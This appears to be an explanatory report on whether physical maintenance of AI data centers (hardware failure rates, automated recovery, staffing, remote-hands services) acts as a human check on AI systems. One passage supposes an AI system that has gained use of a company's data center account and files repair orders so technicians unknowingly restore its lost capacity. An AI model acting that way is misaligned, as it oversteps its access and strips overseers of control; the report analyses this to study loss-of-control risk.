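# Physical Maintenance, Power and Hardware Repair in Data Centers as a Lasting Human Chokepoint

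## What an AI data center needs from human hands

An AI data center is an industrial site that houses the computers used to train and run AI systems. Most of the computation happens on GPUs, chips that do huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. A large site holds hundreds of thousands of them, along with the cooling and electrical equipment they need. Companies use these sites for training runs, the weeks or months of computation that produce an AI model, and then for answering users' requests.

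Software handles much of the daily running of an AI data center, and AI systems write and operate more and more of that software. People still do the physical work. Technicians replace broken parts, pipefitters repair the cooling, electricians service the power equipment, and construction crews build new data centers. If the machines would stop without repairs, AI systems need people's cooperation to keep running. This interests people who worry about AI systems slipping out of human control, because it suggests a check that does not depend on getting an AI system's goals right. Such a dependence is called a human chokepoint, meaning a step that only people can perform and without which AI systems would stop running or growing. Whether data center work is a human chokepoint depends on what equipment a data center contains and who maintains it.

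### From the chip to the fence

Microsoft's Fairwater site in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, is a good example. Microsoft (2026) declared it fully operational in June, and Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* (2025) describes its design. The GPUs sit on server boards beside ordinary processors, memory and storage. A server is a single computer in its own metal case, and *Operational Risks in Grid Integration of Large Data Center Loads* (2025) gives one with eight GPUs as its example of an AI server. Servers slide into racks, which are steel cabinets about two meters tall. Each Fairwater rack links 72 GPUs so tightly that they work as one very large processor.

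Faster and longer links then join the racks into a cluster of many servers that can work on one job. Much of this wiring is optical fiber. Each end of a fiber has a transceiver, a small plug-in module that turns electrical signals into light and back. Microsoft stacked the Fairwater racks on two floors to keep the cables short. OpenAI says its site in Abilene, Texas, has enough fiber to circle the Earth 16 times, according to *Inside a multibillion dollar AI data center* (Goldman and Rapp, 2026).

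Nearly all the electricity that enters a rack leaves it as heat. Microsoft puts the heat from one rack of Nvidia's GB300 generation at about 136 kilowatts. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by the Virginia legislature's audit commission, gives the demand of a town of 10,000 people as roughly 10 megawatts, so just over 70 of these racks would match the town. Moving air cannot carry that much heat away. At Fairwater, a closed loop of pipes brings cold liquid into the servers and carries the warmed water to cooling fins along the sides of the building, where 172 twenty-foot fans chill it. The site has 72.6 miles of mechanical piping, and in GB300 racks a leak-detection cable lines every server tray because a drip can ruin expensive electronics.

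*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) lists the usual power chain, which begins with a medium-voltage connection to the utility. It continues through transformers, which lower the voltage, and switchgear, the heavy breakers that route current and cut it off. An uninterruptible power supply, usually a bank of batteries, briefly carries the load until the backup generators start. JLARC described backup generators as universal in 2024. Microsoft has since built a site near Atlanta, a sister to Fairwater, where the GPUs have neither on-site generation nor an uninterruptible supply because the local grid is reliable enough, according to its *Infinite scale* (2025). This saves money and time and leaves the site's own staff fewer machines to maintain, but it makes the site depend more on the people who run the grid.

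Atlanta does keep some energy storage, to smooth swings in its power use. GPUs working on one job speed up and slow down together, and Song, Kong and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Grid to Chip* that the resulting rapid swings can disturb the grid. Large sites often have their own substation and power lines running directly to the high-voltage grid. The grounds, 315 acres in Fairwater's case, also need security, and JLARC lists floodlights, fencing and access controls as common measures.

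### Work through software and work by hand

When a GPU stops responding during a training run, monitoring software flags the fault, and the scheduler, a program that assigns jobs to machines, moves the work to a spare server. A script can then reset the chip, reload its settings and restart the server. Operators can usually restart even a completely frozen server remotely, because most servers have a small separate controller that can cut and restore the power over the network. None of these steps requires anyone to enter the room, and an AI system with the right access permissions could do all of them.

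If the GPU still does not respond, somebody has to go to it. The first repair is often reseating, which means pulling a part out of its socket and putting it back. An advertisement for an *L1 Data Center Technician*, an entry-level job on GPU supercomputers, lists reseating and swapping network, power and data cables, exchanging server trays by set procedures, and answering on-call requests promptly. The employer invites recent graduates to apply, so many of these tasks require someone on site with good instructions more than they require years of training.

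Other work does take years of training. JLARC notes that a data center has hundreds of electrical and mechanical components which wear out and need replacing, and that is licensed electricians' and pipefitters' territory. The computers turn over too, typically every five years. At that pace a site with 200,000 GPUs in 72-GPU racks would exchange about eleven racks a week. (Five years reflects what is worth running more than what still runs, so an operator with no new chips to buy could stretch it.)

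The line between remote and hands-on work can move. Software acts on the physical world only through switches, valves and motors that somebody has already installed. It can start a diesel generator because an electrician wired the starter to a controller, but it cannot fill the tank. Engineers can bring more of a site under remote control by adding such connections. Atlanta's software already smooths the site's power draw by giving the GPUs extra work when activity drops, which might otherwise require more equipment on the floor. But people have to install each addition, and the new valves and motors eventually wear out too.

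### Who does the work

Building a site takes thousands of people (nearly 10,000 over two years at Fairwater), but running one takes far fewer. Data center companies told JLARC that a typical 250,000-square-foot building has about 50 full-time workers, or one for every 5,000 square feet, compared with one for every 650 at some distribution centers. About half of the 50 are contractors, including electricians, pipefitters and guards. Goldman and Rapp cite a US Chamber of Commerce figure of fewer than 200 local jobs at a typical data center.

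The big AI sites employ more people for their size. Microsoft reported nearly 550 full-time employees at Fairwater in June 2026 and expects about 800 in the village once a second facility is fully operational. JLARC's ratio would predict only about 240 people for Fairwater's 1.2 million square feet, less than half the reported number. Denser racks and liquid cooling probably explain part of the gap, and a newly opened site may need extra staff while its faults are being found. Oracle (2026) expects to hire nearly 8,000 people across four states once its AI data centers are operational, but that forecast covers far more than technicians, and Oracle has an interest in winning local goodwill.

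Headcounts of this kind overstate how many people could repair a server on a given night. The operations jobs that Microsoft (2025) lists for its Wisconsin sites include campus management, training and security as well as mechanical and electrical engineers. Staff also work in shifts. If each person works about 40 of the week's 168 hours, 550 employees spread evenly would put about 130 on site at any moment, among hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

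These workers do not all work for the same employer. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the Abilene site has 824 megawatts of computing equipment. Oracle owns the chips there and OpenAI uses them. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Datacenter Hardware Operations Technician Lead, Industrial Compute* describes a senior employee who works on site five days a week, coordinates repairs and replacements with Oracle's operations teams and the equipment makers, and plans the stock of spare parts. OpenAI's more junior *Site Operations Technician* walks the halls to look for problems, audits racks, helps with deliveries and oversees contractors, and must be able to lift equipment and climb ladders.

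Smaller customers often have no staff of their own on site. They rent space in a building that another company runs and use "remote hands", on-site technicians who do physical tasks on instruction from people or software elsewhere. Digital Realty's *Remote Hands API* offers technicians around the clock, at an hourly rate or in packages. An API lets one program send requests to another, so the customer's own software can create a job and follow its progress.

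Equinix's *Order equipment installation* shows what such a job looks like at another large operator. The customer's program logs in and sends a short structured message. It contains the location of the customer's cage (a fenced-off area of the floor), a courier tracking number for the device, and the place to mount it, which is "Front and center" in the sample. It also includes requests for the technician to connect the cables, switch the machine on, label the wires and send a photograph, along with a preferred date and the names of people to contact. The sample doesn't describe what the machine is for. Equinix's system replies with an order number.

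### Need, leverage and duration

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) adds the condition that regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible.

Physical dependence matters to both halves of that threshold. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole classification on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". A fleet of machines that decays without human repair at first seems to belong in the first category, since people could in principle wait for it to fail. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also counts scenarios in which people passively cede control, and technicians who keep filling orders as usual would fit that description. The idea of a human chokepoint therefore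 combines three claims, each of which could be true without the others.

An AI data center needs human hands if its AI systems would stop without human physical work. How long they would take to stop matters, since a site that fails an hour after the last technician leaves is very different from one that keeps running poorly for years. Staying in operation is also separate from growing, because existing servers might run for a long time even if nobody builds new ones.

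The claim that maintenance workers have leverage means that they could notice a problem, refuse to continue, or stop the machines. They need information to notice a problem. Refusing works only if no one else will do the job, and stopping a running system requires access to something like a breaker, which the person who swaps cables may not have.

An AI system can need human technicians without that need giving them any control over it. Suppose an AI system has gained the use of a company's account at a rented data center, and one of the servers it runs on fails. It orders a replacement, has a courier deliver it, and files an installation request like the Equinix sample. A technician unpacks the server, mounts it, plugs it in and takes the photograph. The system could not have restored the lost capacity without the technician, but the technician never had a reason to refuse. Equinix's *Submit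 a Smart Hands Order* does let a customer ask for a phone call to a named contact before work starts, but whoever files the order, in this case the AI system, decides whether to request the call.

The example has limits. The order depends on valid credentials and a paying account, so the account's owner might have noticed what the technician could not. Staff at a dedicated campus like Abilene also know whose AI models they are keeping in service. The example still shows that the number of humans in the loop is a poor measure of how much control they have.

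Duration is the claim that need and leverage will both last long enough to matter, and informed people disagree about it by decades. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, of the evaluation group METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered robotics for years, debate when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra uses this term for AI systems and machines that could maintain and copy themselves if all humans died. They would have to run mines, chip factories and power plants as well as data centers, and Cotra guesses that this takes tens of millions of people today. The number also matters for leverage, because once it falls to thousands or hundreds, Cotra points out, a few coerced people or willing defectors might be enough. Cotra thinks full self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance of it within twenty years below 10 percent,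 and his median estimate is fifty years.

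## How often hardware fails in large training runs

An AI data center's need for technicians depends first on how often its machines break. Most public figures come from training runs, because a company that loses hours of work on thousands of GPUs has good reason to record why. These companies mostly count interruptions, which are unplanned stops of a training run, whether or not any part needs physical repair. The figures therefore measure how fragile a run is much better than how much work technicians have.

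### Why one GPU can stop thousands

A large AI model does not fit on one GPU, so a training run spreads it over many GPUs and usually trains several copies at once on different data. In each step, every GPU processes its share of the data and calculates how the model's parameters, its internal numbers, should change. The GPUs then add up these changes and all apply the same update. The next step starts only when every GPU's contribution has arrived, which is why engineers call this synchronous training.

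*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes runs at Meta in which a step takes about 20 seconds. If a GPU fails during a step, the others must wait. The standard communication software fixes the list of participating GPUs at startup, so it cannot continue without the failed one. Operators stop the whole job, bring in a spare server, and restart every GPU from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the run's state.

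Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *L4*, examined 428 failure reports from a large cloud platform, where the average job used 941 AI chips. Hardware was the most common root cause, and it was far more common than in earlier studies of ordinary data processing. They attribute this to synchronous training, in which a single fault can crash the whole job.

If a part fails on average every *T* hours and a run needs *N* of them, one will fail about every *T*/*N* hours. *MCCL* (2026) repeats an estimate that a link between a network card and its switch lasts five years (43,800 hours) on average. A run with 100,000 such links would lose one about every 26 minutes.

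But that result depends on the assumed five-year lifetime. Borrill (2026), in *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, cites Alibaba's finding that 0.057% of its links of this type fail in a month. This works out to an average life of nearly 150 years per link, and one failure about every 13 hours among 100,000 links. That lifetime is almost 30 times the five-year figure, which therefore works better as an illustration than as a forecast.

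### Meta's 32,000-GPU job

The most useful recent measurements come from Salpekar and colleagues, who describe a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. It had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At eight GPUs per server, that is about 4,000 servers and nine interruptions a day, or one about every two and a half hours. The job's effective training time, the share of elapsed time in which it made progress, was still 95-97%.

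The paper lists 678 interruptions by cause, which at nine a day would be about ten weeks of running. Faults in the GPUs' memory caused the most, 22.9%. Devices on the PCIe bus, the wiring inside a server that joins GPUs, storage drives and network cards to the main processor, caused 18.0%. Time-outs in the communication software caused 9.0%, faulty GPU computation 7.4%, software bugs 7.1%, network switches and cables 5.3%, and solid-state drives 4.4%. System cooling caused two interruptions, or 0.3%.

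The cooling figure is a poor measure of how much maintenance the pipes and pumps need. The list records a cooling fault as one interruption whether it overheats one server or a whole row, and it leaves out faults that a backup pump covers.

Salpekar and colleagues classify 78% of the interruptions as hardware-related, which is a generous count. The listed causes that are clearly hardware add up to roughly 72%, even with host maintenance included, so the total probably includes some vaguer ones, such as kernel faults (crashes in the core of the operating system) or unexplained reboots. The 78% also includes drive failures, many of which came from a bug in the drives' firmware (the software built into a device) that locked them into read-only mode. Firmware bugs are usually fixed with an update.

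Meta expects a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. Its paper calls this figure an estimate in one place and attributes it to production data in another. Meta's only test near that size was a short run on 98,000 GPUs, during which it shut down a group of GPUs on purpose, so the test could not have measured a natural failure rate. It seems safer to treat the figure as an estimate. If it is right, and every restart takes the 10 minutes Meta measured, a fully synchronous run would make progress only 44% of the time. Meta therefore wrote software that lets most of a run continue while one part recovers.

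### The same rate for every run

Dividing raw counts by servers and days makes runs of different sizes easier to compare. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers the training of an earlier Meta model on 16,384 GPUs, or 2,048 servers at eight GPUs each. In 54 days, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions, plus 47 planned ones for things like firmware upgrades. The unexpected interruptions averaged 7.8 a day, or 3.8 per 1,000 servers per day, compared with 2.3 for the later and larger job.

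The estimate for 100,000 GPUs is one failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. Those GPUs fill 12,500 servers, so the rate is 6.4 failures per 1,000 servers per day.

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers two jobs on a cluster of 9,600 GPUs, or 1,200 servers. ByteDance's system resolved 143 incidents in a three-month job and 80 in a one-month job by removing machines from the job and restarting it. These counts exclude restarts for code changes.

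Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a much smaller cluster of 504 newer B200 GPUs in 63 servers, which had 17 failures in 55 days. With so few failures, random variation alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 8 per 1,000 servers per day.

Older runs did far worse for their size. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) cites Meta's training logs for its OPT-175B model, which record more than 40 interruptions in two weeks on only 992 A100 GPUs, the generation before the H100s that trained Llama 3. *TrainMover* (2024) cites another Meta figure, an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a 1,024-GPU job.

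IBM's figure, by contrast, counts servers that went down, whatever job they were running at the time. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports it as 2-5% of servers having a hardware failure each month, with many of them needing repair by the vendor. The range covers two years in which about 2% of IBM's servers crashed in an average month and 5% in the worst month.

| Run or cluster | Size | What the figure counts | Per 1,000 servers per day |
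|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B (*Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures*) | 992 GPUs | Over 40 interruptions in two weeks | at least 23 |
| Meta job (*TrainMover*) | 1,024 GPUs | One failure per 7.9 hours | 24 |
| Llama 3 (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*) | 16,384 GPUs | 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days | 3.8 |
| ByteDance, three-month job (Wan and colleagues) | 9,600 GPUs | 143 incidents that ended in eviction | 1.3 |
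| ByteDance, one-month job (Wan and colleagues) | 9,600 GPUs | 80 incidents that ended in eviction | 2.2 |
| B200 cluster (Lablup) | 504 GPUs | 17 failures in 55 days | 4.9 |
| Meta's recurring job (Salpekar and colleagues) | about 32,000 GPUs | Unexpected interruptions | 2.3 |
| Meta's estimate (Salpekar and colleagues) | 100,000 GPUs | One failure every 18 minutes | 6.4 |
| IBM (Li and colleagues) | – | 2-5% of servers a month | 0.7-1.6 |

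### Why the rates differ

Better chips explain part of the drop in failure rates since the A100 runs. *TrainMover* cites a finding that the H100 lasts twice as long between failures as the A100. But the rate fell about sixfold between OPT-175B and Llama 3, so something else improved too, possibly operators' ability to find bad servers. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) describes "lemon" servers at Meta that passed the normal health checks but repeatedly made jobs fail. After engineers began looking for them, the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more GPUs fell from 14% to 4%.

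The same thing seems to have happened between Llama 3 and the 32,000-GPU job. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of Llama 3's 419 interruptions, or 35% (the Llama 3 paper prints 30.1%). That is 1.3 per 1,000 servers per day, compared with under 0.2 in the newer job. This drop accounts for roughly three quarters of the fall in the overall interruption rate from 3.8 to 2.3. The rate of interruptions from GPU memory fell only slightly, from about 0.65 to 0.53.

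Salpekar and colleagues attribute the change to fixes for specific faults and to the aggressive isolation of malfunctioning GPUs. An isolated server no longer interrupts anything, so it drops out of the statistics, but it is still broken. If nobody repairs these servers, the interruption rate can keep improving while the number of broken servers grows.

The effect of scale is harder to explain. If servers failed independently, large and small runs would have the same failure rate per 1,000 servers. At the rate of the 32,000-GPU job, 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 50 minutes. At Llama 3's rate, they would have one every 30 minutes, which agrees with an estimate by Erben and colleagues that Lablup cites. Meta's 98,000-GPU test had failures more often than either rate predicts, at one every 18 minutes. The chip generation is unlikely to be the reason, because both the test and Llama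 3 used H100s. The network is a more likely cause, since a run of that size spans several buildings and sends traffic through extra switches and links.

New equipment may also raise the failure rate. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes training on a brand-new cluster, which was expected to have more faulty GPUs for that reason. *SIGMA* (2025), on training with early-life chips, reports that reliability improved steadily as engineers screened out faulty servers before each job. Early problems don't always come from bad parts. *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026) reports that unplanned unavailability of a network card designed by Meta fell from 9.11% to 0.74% over six months. The main cause of the early unavailability was a boot problem that engineers fixed in firmware.

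Teams also count different things. Llama 3's rate would rise from 3.8 to 4.2 if it included planned stops. ByteDance's entries in the table exclude incidents that engineers fixed by reverting to older code, and Lablup counts machine failures, some of which may not have stopped a run. Given these inconsistencies, the differences among the recent runs are too small to mean much. Recent clusters seem to have roughly one to five interruptions or similar failures per 1,000 servers per day, and Meta's estimate for 100,000 GPUs is slightly higher.

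### Wrong answers without an error message

Some faulty chips keep running and return wrong numbers without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) traces the lasting kind to defects that factory tests missed, weak spots that fail early in a chip's life, and wear with age. Such a fault may show up only at certain temperatures or voltages, which makes it hard to reproduce. Cosmic rays can also occasionally flip a bit, but each flip is a one-time error.

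Synchronous training lets the error spread because all the GPUs apply the same pooled update. One corrupted contribution reaches every copy of the model, and by then its origin is hard to see. The harm depends on which bit is wrong. Tyagi and colleagues give an example in which one wrong bit turns 3.141 into 3,248, while an error in a less significant bit only slightly reduces precision.

They simulated defects in the H100's circuit design, collected more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output, and injected patterns of this kind into 7,664 training runs. The models tolerated rare errors well, but even a moderate error rate could make training collapse when the faults hit critical circuits or the run used certain number formats.

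Silent corruption is uncommon in real runs but happens regularly. Meta attributed six of Llama 3's interruptions to it. Tyagi and colleagues report that Google estimated one event every week or two while training its Gemini models. In the 32,000-GPU job, 37 interruptions (5.5%) fell into a category that also covers other numerical errors. The wider category and better detection may explain part of the increase over Llama 3.

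Salpekar and colleagues report that finding the faulty machine took them from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters out of 2 trillion had suddenly jumped to enormous values, and the engineers traced their position in the model to the server that held them. They have since written a test that repeatedly runs the same short training segment, with all randomness switched off, and flags machines whose results differ. At ByteDance, Wan and colleagues needed more than eight hours of stress testing to locate one such fault.

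This type of failure therefore takes the most staff effort, but the work is diagnosis from logs and data, which an AI system with access to the cluster could in principle do. Meta's engineers traced all 37 interruptions to just seven servers, and removing a server from a job takes only a command.

### An interruption is not a repair

If each of those seven servers had needed one technician visit, there would have been seven visits for 37 interruptions. Lablup found a similar concentration over 73 days, when three of its 63 servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions, the decisions to keep a server out of a job. An exclusion doesn't prove that a server is defective, since operators also exclude servers that are merely slow, or as a precaution.

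Many hardware faults also clear without a new part. Of Lablup's 17 failures, 10 came with an Nvidia error code, and the recommended first response to each of those codes is to restart the program, reset the GPU or reboot the server. Network link faults are often temporary too. Borrill reproduces an industry projection that assumes an optical transceiver has a hard failure once in 10 million hours and a "flap", a brief loss of connection, once in 300,000. On those assumptions, a link would flap about 33 times for every hard failure.

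Some failures that look like hardware faults come from software. Wan and colleagues looked at a month of incidents in jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs and found 62 illegal memory accesses, an error that a damaged memory chip can cause. Faulty user code caused 41 of them. ByteDance's evictions also overstate the number of broken machines, because when the system cannot tell which server is at fault, it removes the whole group that might contain it. Losing a few healthy machines wastes less computing capacity than leaving thousands idle during a search.

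Almost nobody publishes how many parts people replaced, which is the number that matters most here. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) is an exception. It reports 58 incidents on a cluster of cheap second-hand GPUs, of which 8 (14%) required a new device: five processors, two network cards and one GPU. Restarts fixed the rest. The cluster was small, used old machines, and served models rather than training them, so this share may not apply to frontier training runs.

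IBM's crash rate gives another rough estimate of how many servers need repair. At 2% a month, a site with 100,000 GPUs would have about 250 of its 12,500 servers crash each month, or eight a day. At the worst month's rate of 5%, about 20 would crash each day. Applying the *DumpsterCluster* share to Meta's 2.3 interruptions gives four a day. Both methods give several times fewer servers to repair than interruptions, which would number about 29 a day at the rate of the 32,000-GPU job and 80 by Meta's estimate. Fairwater, which has hundreds of thousands of GPUs, probably has over a hundred people on site at any moment, so repairing broken servers alone would not keep them very busy.

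This could still be too low, because interruption counts also miss physical work. A server can keep running on a second fan or power supply after the first one fails, so the record of the run doesn't show the replacement. Spare servers can break before they are used. Reseating a cable takes a person but no new part, so even a perfect log of replacements would leave it out. Slow machines are also easy to miss. Lablup cites a study of clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs in which 59% of large jobs suffered from stragglers, parts that still worked but slowed the rest of the job.

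The *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025), on a family of Chinese language models, lists 36 optical module failures during one model's main training phase. These made up 19% of hardware failures, which implies about 190 in all. The report also gives an average of four days between failures of the core cluster hardware. At that rate, 190 failures would take about two years, longer than such training normally lasts. Either most of the failures did not count as core hardware failures, or the four-day average covers only the period after engineers had improved the cluster.

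Optical modules made up a far larger share there than network parts did in Meta's job, where switches and cables together caused 5.3% of interruptions. The difference matters because people replace these modules by hand, one at a time, and a large site has many of them.

The missing figures probably exist. *From ASIC to Fleet* compares ten months of repairs to Meta's own network card and to a supplier's card, and reports that repairs to Meta's card needed a hardware swap less often. Meta could presumably measure this for a whole training cluster too.

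## What software can recover without a technician

Most interruptions end long before anyone repairs anything, because software usually restarts the run on a spare server. The broken server stays in its rack until a technician gets to it. How much a data center relies on its technicians from day to day depends on how much of this process runs without people and how long the repair can wait.

### One failure from start to finish

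If one GPU in a 10,000-GPU run loses its connection to the rest of its server, the other GPUs finish their share of the step and wait. Without special monitoring, they wait until the communication software times out, which takes about ten minutes by default. Wan and colleagues report that ByteDance shortens this wait with a small program on every server that detects a lost GPU within 10 seconds and a crashed network card within 30.

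A person or a program then has to find the faulty server. This is easy when the server raises an error, but a hang often leaves no message, because every GPU in the run is waiting for another. Salpekar and colleagues built a tool at Meta that records which data exchanges each GPU has joined, collecting these records every 5 to 20 seconds. The tool uses them to work out which GPUs are waiting for which, and so to find the one holding up all the others. Meta's engineers tested it by deliberately causing about 1,500 failures in dozens of jobs that used hundreds of GPUs each. The tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases and included it in a short list of candidates in the rest.

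Those were deliberately induced hangs in fairly small jobs, so the tool may do worse on real failures. Still, this kind of diagnosis used to take far more work. On the cloud platform that Jiang and colleagues studied, engineers had to read logs in 89.9% of the 428 failures from 2023 and 2024. The team then wrote a log-analysis program that ranked the faulty server among its five most likely candidates 80% of the time.

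Silent data corruption, which Meta's engineers often still trace by hand, is harder because nothing hangs. ByteDance automated part of the search by replaying a reduced version of the training job on small groups of servers. For example, with 24 servers numbered 0 to 23, the system first splits them into six groups of four neighbors and finds the error in the group with servers 12 to 15. It then regroups them by their remainder after division by six and finds the error in the group with remainder 1 (servers 1, 7, 13 and 19). Only server 13 is in both groups. The method works if the error recurs during the replay and only one server is at fault, which Wan and colleagues found to be the usual case.

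Once the software suspects a server is faulty, it evicts it by taking it out of the job and blocking its network address. ByteDance's system does this immediately for a lost GPU or a failed disk, but waits for repeated alerts of network faults because links often recover by themselves. Eviction does not require a full diagnosis. In one hang, the software narrowed the trouble to six servers, evicted them all and brought in replacements. The run resumed long before engineers found, after several days of background stress testing, that two of the six had defective GPU cores.

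The replacements come from a pool of spare servers that have passed health checks, have the training software installed and wait in a low-power sleep mode. ByteDance estimates the chance that any one server fails on a given day, calculates from this how likely each number of failures is across the whole job, and keeps enough spares to cover 99 days out of 100. A job on 1,024 servers needs four spares, which implies that ByteDance expects roughly one failure a day. The calculation covers only a single day, so the pool has to be refilled. New spares can come from elsewhere in the company's fleet, but eventually the fleet has to get servers back from repair.

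Once the spare is in place, the software reloads the latest checkpoint and resumes the run. ByteDance's system can save a checkpoint at every step while slowing training by less than 1%. It keeps copies in the memory of other servers so that removing a whole group of servers does not erase the checkpoints. For errors in GPU programs, the most common failure on its platform, the system had the job running again an average of 93 seconds after the fault was located.

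Restarting by hand took much longer. *Unicron* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a 68-minute restart of a 256-GPU run at Alibaba. The job hung for 30 minutes before timing out, waited 9 minutes after engineers resubmitted it, took 14 minutes to set up its software, and spent 15 minutes repeating lost work.

The sequence ends with a repair ticket for the evicted server, and nobody has to enter the server room before then.

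### What happens to the evicted server

An evicted server first goes through a series of automatic stress tests, which can take many hours. It returns to service if it passes. Otherwise, somebody has to work out which part is at fault, and a typical AI server has more than 100 parts that a technician can replace.

Google now leaves most of this decision to a neural network, as Wen, Markowitz and colleagues (2026) describe in *HardwareDx*. The system represents each server as a graph of its parts and their connections, and attaches test results and error messages to the parts that produced them. An error's location helps identify its cause. If several connected GPUs show the same symptom, the fault is probably in a part they share. The neural network learned from past repairs, including failed attempts, and from a smaller set of cases that experts had labeled.

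For each server, HardwareDx selects the part most likely to be faulty and prescribes a repair. A technician carries it out, and the server goes through the tests again. If the server fails again, HardwareDx takes the earlier attempt into account and prescribes a different repair. After a set number of rounds, the case goes to expert technicians.

Google had run HardwareDx for six months in more than 50 clusters. Compared with the hand-written rules it replaced, it cut downtime by 18.3% on GPU servers and 16.1% on servers with TPUs, Google's own AI chips. More than 95% of the parts it marked as faulty were faulty, and it caught more than 95% of the faulty parts.

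At this point a person must touch the machine. Software can usually find the faulty server on its own, but finding the faulty part sometimes takes a few physical attempts. For example, a technician may reseat a part and test again to see whether the connection was the problem. The technician mostly follows instructions, and human expertise is needed only for cases the system can't solve.

### Restartable and fatal failures

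Many failures never reach this stage because the hardware still works. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) defines a "hardware-operable" failure as one in which the training program stops or hangs but can resume on the same GPUs without a reset, repair or replacement. These restartable failures include memory errors that the GPU confines to one program. The program crashes and the GPU stops using the damaged piece of memory, but the rest of the GPU keeps working.

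Kim and colleagues call all other failures fatal, including those that software can clear remotely by resetting the GPU. The number of fatal failures is therefore an upper limit on the number that need a technician.

Published estimates of the share of failures that a restart can fix differ widely. In 19 ByteDance jobs, each on at least 9,600 GPUs, Wan and colleagues found that restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures. The share was 73% for the 256-GPU run, according to He and colleagues.

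Much of the gap probably comes from the order in which ByteDance tries its remedies, because its system can remove a server from a job before trying a restart that would have fixed it. The system first evicts any server that the monitors have clearly flagged, which resolved 32.5% of failures. If the monitors flag no particular server, the system runs hardware tests and restarts on the same machines only if every test passes. If the restart doesn't work, it returns to an earlier version of the training code, which fixed another 9.2%. The replay method for silent corruption handled 1.2%.

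He and colleagues instead counted the errors that a restart could typically fix, so ByteDance's 22.7% is better read as a minimum for the share that restarts can fix. The 73% that He and colleagues report comes from one much smaller run on a different company's hardware, and it may not hold for larger runs.

The Alibaba figures also seem inconsistent. He and colleagues add that hardware faults required engineers to remove a server "in 37% of cases", but 73% and 37% add up to more than 100%. The 37% may refer only to the hardware faults, which would be the remaining 27% of errors. In that case about 10% of all errors led to a server's removal, which is close to the 14% of incidents on the second-hand *DumpsterCluster* that needed a new device. This reading is a guess, and both clusters were small.

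Restarting a job does not fix a persistent fault. Lablup set its 504-GPU cluster to retry failed jobs automatically after ten minutes and recorded 12 chains of retries. Four chains got training running again, three of them on the first retry. Most of the other eight failed because of software or network problems that a restart could not fix, and one job failed 30 times in a row.

When a restart works, it can be very fast. Kim and colleagues keep a second copy of the training program ready on each GPU, with its network connections already open, and store the model's current state where it survives a crash of the main program. After a restartable failure, the second copy takes over almost where the first one stopped. On clusters of 6 and 72 GPUs, recovery was 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than with the best existing checkpoint systems. In their simulation of a run on 131,072 GPUs, with a restartable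 failure every ten minutes on average, effective training time stayed above 95%. Failures that a restart cannot fix still require an ordinary checkpoint and spare hardware.

Kim and colleagues expect restarts to fix a growing share of GPU errors, because newer chips are better at confining a fault to one program. Larger memories produce more errors per GPU, but a smaller share of those errors would need a repair.

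### Training through a failure

Restarting takes longer as runs get bigger. Salpekar and colleagues found that reopening the network connections between GPUs takes 17 seconds in a run with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds in one with 98,000. The first training step after a restart can take several more minutes, compared with 20 seconds for a normal step. Even with spares standing by, a full restart at the larger size takes up to ten minutes. At Meta's estimated rate of one failure every 18 minutes, a ten-minute restart leaves 8 productive minutes out of every 18, which gives the 44% effective training time.

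Meta's solution stops only the copy of the model, or replica, that was training on the failed server. Its full-size test had 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs each. When one replica fails, the others wait 60 seconds for it, drop it from the group, redo the interrupted step and continue training.

The failed replica restarts with a spare server in place of the broken one. It then has to catch up with the others, which are still training. At the start of a step, it copies the current model from a healthy replica. At the end of the step, the replicas add up their proposed changes to the model. The returning replica contributes zeros, which leave the sum unchanged. Every replica then applies the same update, so all 12 end the step with identical models.

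Meta assumes that rebuilding a replica still takes ten minutes but stalls the whole run for only three of them. During the other seven, 11 of the 12 replicas keep working. The effective training time is then (8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18, or 80%. (The paper prints the fraction as 11/18, which would give 68%, so this looks like a misprint.)

Three minutes is a slightly optimistic figure for the stall. In the test, killing a replica stopped the run for about three minutes, and its return added another 100 seconds. The first stall included 45 seconds from a fault in a feature that smooths the site's power use and another 45 from an ordinary bug. Meta later found fixes for both, which should bring the total down to about three minutes, but had not yet repeated the test at full size. With the measured stalls, the effective time would be a little over 70%.

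The failure rate matters even more. If a cluster of 100,000 GPUs had a failure only about once every 50 minutes, as Meta's 32,000-GPU job suggests, an ordinary synchronous run would reach 80%, and Meta's method would raise this to about 93%.

When replicas are dropped, some steps train on less data, which could harm the finished model. Meta tested this on small models with 256 GPUs, and in the harshest case removed three replicas at once for 4,000 steps. Training became less steady for a while, but the final quality was about the same. No one has checked this over a complete run at 100,000 GPUs.

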